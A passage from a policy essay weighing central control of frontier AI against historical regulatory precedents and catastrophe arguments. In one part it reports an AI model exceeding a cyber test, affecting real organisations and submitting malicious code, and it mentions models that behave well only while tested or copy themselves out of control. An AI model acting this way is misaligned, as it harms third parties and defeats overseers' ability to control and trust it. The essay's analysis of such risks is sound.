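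In reply to the first charge, Amodei says the law would define the process. He wants officials to follow set procedures because he fears "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such procedures would help a company find out why an agency had blocked its model and appeal to somebody independent. But they wouldn't give officials a criterion for how much risk to accept, so a hearing would reveal disagreements about this without settling them. Even if everyone agrees that a model has a one in a thousand chance of helping someone carry out a deadly attack within a year, one official may think that acceptable for a model that also speeds up medical research, while another may not.

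Anthropic's framework recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's SB 53, which counts harms that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability, because the framework refers only to a "significant" risk. Congress could set a probability, but testers would then need to estimate risks far more precisely than they now can, especially for loss of control. If Congress doesn't set one, an evaluator, an agency or a judge will have to decide what "significant" means.

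The charge of self-interest has some force. Karpf says Amodei's proposals would make the whole industry adopt practices that Anthropic has already paid for. The financial thresholds spare small firms, but a start-up that grew past them would have to meet the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, comparing the blueprint's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier.

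On the other hand, critics suspect Anthropic of opposite motives. Akintola thinks it wants the government to have too much power over AI companies, while Hashim read the October draft as an attempt to give the government too little. The company's interests are therefore little help in judging whether a given rule is too strict or too weak. The case for oversight also doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. Consumer Reports and Common Cause don't sell AI models, and they signed a letter calling for the government to write the standards, arguing that AI companies "cannot be trusted" to set them.

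Akintola's point about past abuse is harder to answer. Advocates can reply that officials blocked models without any AI statute, so a defined procedure would be an improvement. But a new law would not by itself remove the older powers officials used. Unless Congress also limited those powers, an export-control order could still restrict a model that had passed every test and received every approval.

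## What the record of earlier regulators shows

Both sides of the AI dispute argue from precedent, and both use aviation as an example. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, an essay against a single federal rule for AI, lists railroads, radio, electricity, telephony, airlines and nuclear power as industries in which central authorities wrongly believed they could foresee the risks. Advocates of oversight point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Marcus cited before the Senate in 2023, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei uses as his model.

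To learn from an earlier regulator's record, one needs to know what researchers measured and how they estimated what would have happened without the regulation, which economists call the counterfactual. Even a sound study may not apply to AI if the industries differ too much. The case for checks before release is stronger when a harm is very large or irreversible, but fast change makes delay more harmful and fixed tests less useful.

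| Case | Worst harm | Reversibility | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Severe injury to thousands of patients | Sales can stop, but injuries remain | Years for each drug |
| Nuclear power | Radiation across a region | Contamination can last for decades | Several years to build a plant |
| Data protection | Exposure of millions of people's private details | A firm can stop collecting data but cannot recall a leak | Months for each app |
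| Civil aviation | Hundreds of deaths in a crash | Regulators can ground every aircraft of a type | Designs stay in service for decades |
| Recombinant DNA | An engineered microbe that spreads (feared in the 1970s) | Nobody could recall it | A few years between major new techniques |
| Frontier AI | A mass-casualty attack or loss of control (feared now) | A developer can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open one | Months for each model |

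### New drugs before and after 1962

Until 1962, the FDA had up to 180 days to block a new drug if its maker had not shown that it was safe. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of that year removed the deadline, required companies to prove that a drug worked, and gave the agency control over clinical trials. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new drugs before and after the change. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with chemical formulas new to the market from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

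Something other than the law might have caused the fall, so Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how many new drugs to expect without it. His equation was:

*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* reflects recent prescription sales, *P* reflects spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of new drugs that companies had already introduced. The other letters are constants that Peltzman estimated from the data. Companies have more reason to develop new drugs when the market is bigger, and less when many drugs already exist. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

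The estimate rests on only 15 years of data. New drug introductions had also been falling before the law, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed. Peltzman's equation accounts for that earlier fall, but not for any new cause that appeared after 1962, such as scientists running out of easy discoveries. His comparison with Britain makes this explanation less likely, because British companies would have had the same problem. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but about half as many in 1966–71.

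Having fewer new drugs would be an improvement if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman tested whether they were by looking at how demand changed as doctors gained experience with new drugs. If advertising had misled doctors before 1962, demand for the drugs introduced then should have dropped once they saw the results, and dropped faster than demand for drugs that had passed the stricter review. He concluded that patients lost far more by missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. This figure leaves out any gain in safety, which he studied separately.

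Critics also point to particular medicines that arrived late. According to an older essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones continued to appear in Britain. The essay partly credits new managers at the responsible FDA division with clearing the backlog, so the length of the delay depended on who ran the office as well as on the law. A more recent paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, estimates that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The harm from delay was obvious to everyone in a pandemic, so officials had less reason than usual to be cautious.

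Supporters of drug regulation respond by citing thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, many of them in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who reviewed it, kept asking the company for more evidence and had not approved the drug when doctors abroad discovered the danger. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had not rejected it either, and sees no reason to think the agency would never have approved it. If the FDA would have approved it eventually, the delay protected Americans because people in other countries took the drug first. A pre-release review of an AI model would bring the same benefit only if a similar model were already in use elsewhere and its harm had not spread across borders.

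The thalidomide case supports a narrower law than the one it helped to pass in 1962. Kelsey kept the drug off the market under the old rules, which required proof of safety but not of effectiveness. Peltzman's figures estimate the cost of adding a test of effectiveness, removing the deadline and regulating trials. They do not estimate the cost of safety tests, because companies had to show safety both before and after 1962. Amodei and the sponsors of the bills in Congress want safety tests for AI, and nobody proposes that a developer prove its model is useful.

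The part of the 1962 law most relevant to AI is its control of drug trials. The maker of thalidomide had given the drug to some American doctors to experiment with, under little supervision. The breach at Hugging Face was a similar case of harm before release.

Even the old deadline of 180 days could be long for AI, because it is almost as long as the lead that the best closed models have over open ones in cyber capabilities. Soon after an agency approved a model for defenders, attackers might be able to download a similar one.

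### Why nuclear plants became so expensive

American nuclear plants became much more expensive as the industry gained experience. Roger Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, gives costs of roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 for plants completed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. These figures are in 2010 dollars and exclude interest. Reactors already under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

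According to Pielke, the best-documented cause is that rules changed during construction. The number of regulatory guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied the new requirements to half-built plants, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

It is harder to say how much of the total increase came from regulation. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules raised these costs, but so did poor planning, low morale and builders' reactions to the rules. Workers interviewed at the time said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of problems such as missing tools, overcrowded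 work areas and clashes between crews.

The same researchers also studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radiation from escaping. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff, including inspectors, interfering with work on the site. This may understate the cost of safety, because they classified a new design, with a steel shell five times as thick, as research and development, although its designers were partly trying to make the reactor safer. The 30% figure may not apply to the rest of a plant, because the building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the cost of a whole plant in the early part of the study.

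Other countries provide a rough counterfactual. France repeatedly built a standard reactor in the late 1970s and early 1980s, usually in 65 to 90 months, with only modest cost increases. South Korea's newest reactors in Pielke's data cost about 40% less than its first. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) find in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that China has halved its construction costs over two decades, which they credit to stable regulation, domestic suppliers and standard designs.

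These countries differed from the United States in much more than regulation. For example, state-owned companies built their plants and learned from one project to the next. Eash-Gates and colleagues also warn that independently verified cost data are largely missing for China, Japan and South Korea. Central control also brought problems, such as a scandal over the certification of parts that delayed several Korean reactors after 2012. Still, strict oversight of a dangerous technology does not have to raise its cost tenfold.

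The nuclear record gives libertarians a good argument against changing the rules halfway through a project, but it is not evidence for a decentralised industry over a centralised one. It is also too incomplete to judge regulation as a whole, because these studies do not estimate how many accidents the rules prevented, or how many people died from the pollution of coal plants that ran in place of nuclear ones.

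If the government adds a new test after an AI developer has spent months training a model, the developer may have to redo expensive work, as the owner of a half-built reactor might when rules change. Pielke suggests that regulators should have to find a substantial hazard before they demand changes to a plant under construction. An AI law could similarly apply new tests only to later models unless officials found an urgent danger. Keeping rules stable is harder in AI, though, because a test that suits one generation of models may miss the most serious risks of the next.

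### Apps, investment and invention after GDPR

Data protection law is closer to AI regulation in that it applies to software that developers can change within days. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to have a company erase it, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue. Developers do not need a licence, but complying may require them to pay for legal advice or a data protection officer.

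*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, probably because developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed.

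From these changes, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumer surplus by 32%. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The estimate comes from a model of how people choose between apps, and it leaves out the value of better privacy. Most of the apps that left had few users, so almost all the estimated loss comes from new apps that developers never launched.

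The counterfactual is weak because GDPR applies to companies anywhere in the world that handle European residents' data, which made it hard to find apps the law did not affect. The researchers mainly compared the same market before and after the law. Entry into Apple's store also fell by about half, so a change in Google's own policies is an unlikely explanation. But a maturing app market could have slowed entry into both stores. Entry began to fall before the law took effect, which the researchers attribute to developers preparing for it.

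A survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. About one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey included only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that American investors became less involved in European start-ups after GDPR, including as lead investors, who usually evaluate a company and organise the financing. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), shows Americans' monthly deals in European start-ups falling from about 80 to 50, while their deals at home rose from about 200 in 2014 to 350. But European investors also made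 fewer deals in American start-ups after GDPR, which suggests that the cost of complying in Europe was not the only cause.

The evidence on market concentration is less clear. Websites reduced their use of outside technology suppliers after GDPR, but two studies cited by Janßen and colleagues found the reduction was temporary. Large firms can spread the cost of a lawyer over many more customers, so a law with fixed compliance costs is likely to help them even if it requires no licence.

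This is a serious warning about broad AI laws that would cover every business using a model. It applies much less to a law that covers only the largest developers, as Anthropic proposes, because those developers can afford a compliance department. Smaller companies would still be harmed if the law delayed the frontier models they build their products on.

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) question whether GDPR reduced invention at all. They compared patent applications in computer security and cryptography from 2015–17 with those from 2019–22. Applications from the European Union grew by 22.6%, and American ones by 47.4%. But when they counted only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, European applications grew faster, by 70.9% against 44.2%.

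They treat the international patents as a sign of quality, which is debatable because European research teams cross national borders more easily than American ones. Closer cooperation within Europe would raise the count even if the inventions were no better. Security patents are also a poor guide to what happened to apps. A privacy law could increase demand for encryption while discouraging developers from launching new games, so the patent results do not contradict the findings on apps.

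### What existing AI laws have done so far

Tomić and Dragičević applied the same method to the EU's AI Act and found no decline in European AI patents. Applications grew by 97.9% in Europe and 78.6% in the United States. However, they dated the Act from its proposal in 2021 and had only one year of data after that. Legislators adopted it in 2024, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. During the study period, therefore, no developer had to obey the law, and the EU was also spending heavily on chips and digital research.

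They also estimated that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between European and American research spending as a share of the economy. Differences in industries, public research budgets and capital markets explained much more. This estimate is some evidence against the view that regulation in general explains why Europe spends less on research. But it uses a general index of how strictly countries regulate their product markets, so it does not measure the effect of any AI law.

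*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compares approvals of AI medical devices and patent filings before and after the Act was announced. It finds no sustained, statistically significant change except in one data source, where the averages for EU and other countries differed. Because this study also examines an announcement, it can show whether companies reacted to the prospect of regulation, but not what compliance costs them.

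The evidence on AI laws is thin, and it covers patents, medical devices and investment, not the release of frontier models. California's SB 53 is too recent for a convincing comparison of safety before and after it, especially because serious incidents are rare and developers previously had little duty to report them. If reported incidents rise under the new laws, AI might have become more dangerous, or companies might only be disclosing more incidents.

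### How flying became safer

Studies of drug and app regulation mostly measure the losses it causes and leave out the harm it prevents. Aviation statistics have the opposite limitation, because they count deaths but not the burden of preventing them. Worldwide, the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 750,000 boardings in 1978–87 to one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007, according to figures from Arnold Barnett that MIT News published. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* gives a risk of one in 13.7 million for 2018–22, from research by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra.

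In the late 1990s the FAA set a goal of cutting the fatality rate on American passenger flights by 80% by 2007. Barnett (2019) compared the years 1994–96 with 2007–15 and found that the risk of death per flight had fallen by 95%, from one in 2.9 million to one in 56.1 million. The drop does not prove that the FAA was responsible, because fatal crashes are so rare that a few more or fewer can change a three-year average considerably, and flying became safer in the rest of the world too.

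Aviation combines at least three kinds of control. Regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers, crews and airlines report incidents, and victims' families can sue. The statistics do not show how much each contributed to safety, or how much came from better engines, instruments and training that airlines might have bought anyway. No country offers a useful comparison, with modern aircraft but no safety regulation.

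Barnett's figures suggest that certifying aircraft is only part of the explanation. In 2008–15 the risk per boarding was about one in 20 million in rich countries and one in a million in the least developed group. Airlines in both groups buy many of their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so much of the difference probably comes from maintenance, training, air traffic control and local supervision. Similarly, testing an AI model before release would not be enough if the companies using it were careless. Certification can also fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019.

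Critics of central control and supporters of expert oversight both cite airlines, and the industry's history helps explain why. Until 1978 a federal board controlled which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then abolished those controls but kept safety regulation. Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge applies more to fares and routes than to safety, because engineers can test whether a wing will crack. The risk of flying continued to fall after 1978, so competition was compatible with greater safety when a regulator held all airlines to the same minimum standard.

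Liability works better for aircraft than it would for the worst AI disasters. If a crash kills 200 people and courts award $5 million for each, insurers can cover the $1 billion total. The airline and the manufacturer therefore have a reason to prevent even the worst crash they can reasonably expect, and Shavell's problem of firms that cannot pay damages seldom arises.

Incident reporting is probably the easiest part of aviation regulation to copy. American flight crews have been able to report errors and near misses confidentially since the 1970s, and investigators can learn from them before anyone dies. A reporting duty suits a fast-changing technology because it does not require officials to predict what will go wrong. It would be less reliable for AI than for aviation, because airlines make millions of similar flights each year, while a model's most dangerous behaviour might occur only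 once, in new circumstances.

### When regulators relaxed the rules on genetic engineering

Anyone who accepts precaution at first still has to worry that it will become permanent. In an article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *He on a Hohfeldian Analysis of AI Governance* (2026), Mingdong He argues that systems requiring official permission are hard to relax later. The early history of genetic engineering is a good test of how general this tendency is, and it is a closer parallel to the fear of AI catastrophe than drugs or aviation are.

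In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One fear was that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. Scientists discussed the dangers at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The following year the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and required safer laboratories for others, according to the estimated risk.

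The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and loosened them repeatedly over the next few years. Researchers had found that the weakened laboratory bacteria survived poorly in the human gut, and the feared accidents had not happened. By the early 1980s most routine experiments faced few special requirements. Controls have loosened in other fields too. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that after Congress in 2017 renewed the fees that fund generic drug reviews, on terms that lowered barriers to manufacturing, more companies entered the market and consumers paid less.

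The NIH did loosen its controls on genetic engineering, but the conditions were favourable. It had written the rules as guidelines attached to its own funding, so it could change them without an act of Congress. It also wanted the research to succeed, and the scientists who had warned of the risks helped to judge the new evidence. An AI agency whose only mandate was to prevent harm would have less reason to give up its powers.

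The absence of accidents is also ambiguous, because the guidelines may have prevented one or the original fears may have been exaggerated. The experiments on bacterial survival were more informative because they tested a specific step in the feared chain of events. A comparable approach to AI would identify steps that a disaster depends on, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, and test each separately.

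Reassuring results would be harder to rely on for AI. A bacterium that could not survive in the gut in 1977 was unlikely to gain that ability by 1978, while the next AI model may be able to do things the last one could not. Officials could drop a test for a model that had passed it, but before dropping it for the next one, they would need a reason to expect that model to pass too.

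## Whether the risk of catastrophe changes the answer

Many people who would never require a license to develop word processors or web browsers would require one for frontier AI, because they fear a failure that nobody could learn from. Their argument has four steps.

1. Some AI systems could cause mass harm that nobody can reverse.
2. A government that waits for evidence of such harm will therefore act too late.
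3. Only a central authority can stop every developer from building or releasing such a system.
4. Central control over AI development is therefore justified.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the argument leaves out any harm that the control itself might do. It also does not specify how large the catastrophe would be. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sets the threshold for the devastation of civilisation at the death of 15% of the world's population (now more than a billion people), or the loss of over half of world output for more than a decade. An attack on a group of hospitals could easily pass California's threshold and fall far short of Bostrom's. Evidence of the smaller danger can justify some regulation, but not powers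 that would make sense only against the larger one.

### Whether the warning would come in time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers whom Howard cites, doubt the first two steps. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its developer's or user's intent, by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because no observations made now can show whether the war will happen.

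Narayanan and Kapoor doubt a disaster of this kind mainly because organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done less important work reliably. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put a similar machine in charge of a factory. An AI system that behaves well only while people are testing it would be harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception.

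The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that this loop will end with models far more capable than any these arguments consider. Narayanan and Kapoor's process of gradual trust works best when each system resembles the last, so if that happens, a good record in minor jobs will be weak evidence about what a much more capable successor will do.

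Tests in 2026 produced evidence of how large the danger was and how fast it could grow. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had built a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

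AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

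AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

It is still strong evidence that AI could help someone do serious damage. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet this standard. But companies usually recover from break-ins. Irreversible mass harm would require much more, such as attacks that disabled power or water across a country for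 longer than people could cope.

The second step of the argument depends on evidence of harm being the only evidence available. Zero Energy provided evidence of a dangerous ability before anyone had used it to cause a disaster, so governments need not choose between guessing and waiting for victims. But the warning was short. AISI's April and December reports were less than eight months apart. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it about a week later, and the public learned the result roughly two weeks after the launch. A government that wanted to act on such a result before release would need early access to the model and the power to act within days.

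The evidence on misalignment is more mixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project, for example, though AISI reported no resulting harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that testers discovered the behaviour and could study it. But they assume that early trials keep mistakes small and contained, and AISI had deliberately given this model internet access.

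METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its models as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training could be relied on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

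The reviews suggest that the models of July 2026 probably could not have caused a catastrophe by themselves. That conclusion rests on the models' limited abilities, so it becomes less reassuring as models improve. The reviews also show the limits of relying on research to resolve the question. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want the law to require more transparency so that outsiders can gather better evidence.

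### Policing everyone or strengthening defences

The third step is the claim that if an AI system could help a few people kill millions, only a central authority could protect everyone. Bostrom gives the most developed version of this idea, and he applies it to technology in general.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and they could not have deterred everyone from using it, because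 a few people would destroy a city even if they were certain to be caught.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can make states cooperate on vital matters, and people's motives vary widely. For a technology like the easy bomb, the remedy would be policing that could intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for suspicious movements. The scheme would also need global governance strong enough to stop any country from opting out, since one unsupervised attacker might be enough to cause devastation.

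Bostrom does not propose introducing such a system now. He regards the truth of his hypothesis as an open question and says he offers no judgement on the overall balance of arguments. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises him, complains that people often miss how conditional his claim is. But Bostrom argues that a surveillance system would take years to build, whereas a scientific paper and a clever blog post might create the danger within days. He therefore considers developing the capacity in advance and keeping it mostly unused, though he admits that this too would make oppression more likely.

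Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that very few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Their rarity matters more if an attack needs a large team than if one person can carry it out. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause a catastrophe and impossible to deter, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide.

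No bill before Congress would give anyone close to this much control. An American regulator could not stop developers in other countries or recall an open-weight model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports on AISI tests in which open models were about four months behind the frontier in cyber skills overall and about seven months behind on the 32-step network attack. Taken literally, the claim that somebody must stop every developer is an argument for something like Bostrom's world authority. The bills have to be justified by the more modest claim that a delay of some months would help people prepare.

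Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the question in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that a short delay can help defenders, and they have little objection to voluntary testing before release, but they oppose restrictions meant to keep an ability out of circulation permanently. Nuclear controls could work, at enormous cost, because bombs depend on a scarce material. AI has no such bottleneck, because many people know how to build models and training keeps getting cheaper. A government determined to maintain the restrictions would have to limit open-weight models first, then customers' access to closed ones, and eventually research. If it relied on these restrictions alone, a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat them.

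Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand and recover from harm. They cite software security as a precedent. Anyone has long been able to download fuzzers, tools that feed unusual inputs into programs to find flaws far faster than a person could. Attackers had the same tools as defenders, but defenders could use them on the full code of their own systems and fix what they found. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that past transitions did not go smoothly. Teenagers once brought down some of the largest websites in the world, and many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly protected.

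Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, developed a similar idea into a broader programme in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He argues that people should speed up whatever makes defence easier than attack, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software that its users can check for flaws, rather than speed up or slow down all technology. He also argues that places where defence is easy tend to be freer, because nobody needs a powerful ruler for protection, and cites mountainous Switzerland as an example. Bostrom had earlier proposed a similar principle, differential technological development, which favours protective technologies over dangerous ones. He thought it useful for buying time but insufficient against dangers that persist for decades.

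Buterin has since accepted that defence may not arrive soon enough. In a sequel published in January 2025, he wrote that if superintelligence could be only a few years away, the world may also have to slow down dangerous work. He preferred to start with liability. If that proved too weak, he would consider a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working without weekly approval from three international bodies. Each approval would apply to every chip at once, so the bodies could not favour or punish particular companies. This would leave far less room for abuse than an agency that rules on models one at a time, but it would still need the cooperation of every country that makes advanced chips.

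How well resilience works depends on the number of attackers. Dean Ball describes a series of imperfect checks against biological weapons: safeguards in AI models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of outbreaks, and rapid production of vaccines. If each check independently stopped half of all attempts, one in 16 would succeed. If ten people tried over a decade, there would be about an even chance that all of them failed. If 8,000 people tried, as in Bostrom's scenario, about 500 would succeed. Better checks would improve those figures, but the checks may also fail together, since a capable AI model could help an attacker plan around all of them.

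Resilience would therefore protect well against most of the dangers that researchers have demonstrated so far, but poorly against a true black ball. It also needs a competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the United States has been bad at the patient legislation and funding that resilience requires, and that restricting a few AI companies is politically easier. Tabarrok's prediction that politicians will neglect long-term risks applies to securing hospital computers and funding vaccine factories as much as to licensing.

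### The risk that control adds

Even a perfectly effective authority might not be worth having. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist at George Mason University, considers this possibility in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a 2008 essay for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. He asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last longer. War destroyed Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China softened from within. He gives two main explanations. Leaders died, and their successors were often less committed. Rulers and subjects could also see that freer countries were richer, which undermined their belief in the system.

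New technology could weaken both protections. Longer lives would postpone the succession, and better surveillance or ways of screening people for obedience would help rulers choose loyal successors. A world government would remove the foreign examples. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He acknowledges that these numbers are guesses, but the differences between them reflect his argument that a world state created to prevent one permanent disaster could bring about another.

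Bostrom agrees that this is a serious danger. He writes that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, the result could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. AI would add to the danger if, as Patel fears, obedient machines replaced soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders.

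Caplan's argument is much weaker against a national agency than against a world state. The Federal Aviation Administration has blocked unsafe aircraft for decades without bringing the United States closer to tyranny, and under a national AI agency, people could still compare the country with others. Critics reply that a limited agency may not stay limited. When open-weight models reach the capabilities covered by a ban, officials must either accept that the ban has failed or ask for stronger powers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials, who find it intolerable that everyone could own such a capable technology, to clash with people who consider the likely restrictions illiberal.

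Kapoor and Narayanan offer a way to judge where a proposal lies between these extremes. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. A statute that let an agency block models would usually meet the first two criteria but not the third. An emergency order to withdraw a model, issued without published reasons, could meet all three. By this measure, Congress could make control considerably less dangerous without giving up control.

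### A comparison with illustrative numbers

Simple arithmetic makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Let *r* be the risk of an AI catastrophe without central control, *s* the share of that risk which control would remove, and *a* the risk of an equally bad and lasting catastrophe that control would add, such as a tyranny nobody could overthrow. If the two disasters never happen together, the total risk with control is:

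*r* × (1 − *s*) + *a*

Control reduces the total risk only if *r* × *s* is greater than *a*. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | *r* | *s* | *a* | Total with control | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 30% | 1% | 8% | Control |
| AI is less dangerous | 2% | 30% | 1% | 2.4% | No control |
| Control stops very little | 10% | 5% | 1% | 10.5% | No control |
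| Control is easy to abuse | 10% | 30% | 5% | 12% | No control |
| AI is extremely dangerous, and control is easy to abuse | 80% | 30% | 5% | 61% | Control |

In the starting case, control removes three percentage points of risk and adds one. The verdict changes if *r* falls below about 3.3%, if *s* falls below 10%, or if *a* rises above 3%. The last two rows help explain why Ngo thought that people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and people who put it above 80% should stop acting as allies. The two groups can agree completely about how well an agency would work and how easily a president could abuse it, and still reach opposite conclusions.

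How much risk control adds and removes also depends on its form. Caplan's estimate for a single world state is 20 percentage points higher than his overall estimate. If control added that much risk, it would be a mistake when *r* is 10%, even if it prevented every AI catastrophe. A national testing agency under strict judicial review might add very little risk, but it would also remove less, because it could not reach foreign and open-weight developers. The vague legal terms Patel warns about would increase *a* without necessarily increasing *s*.

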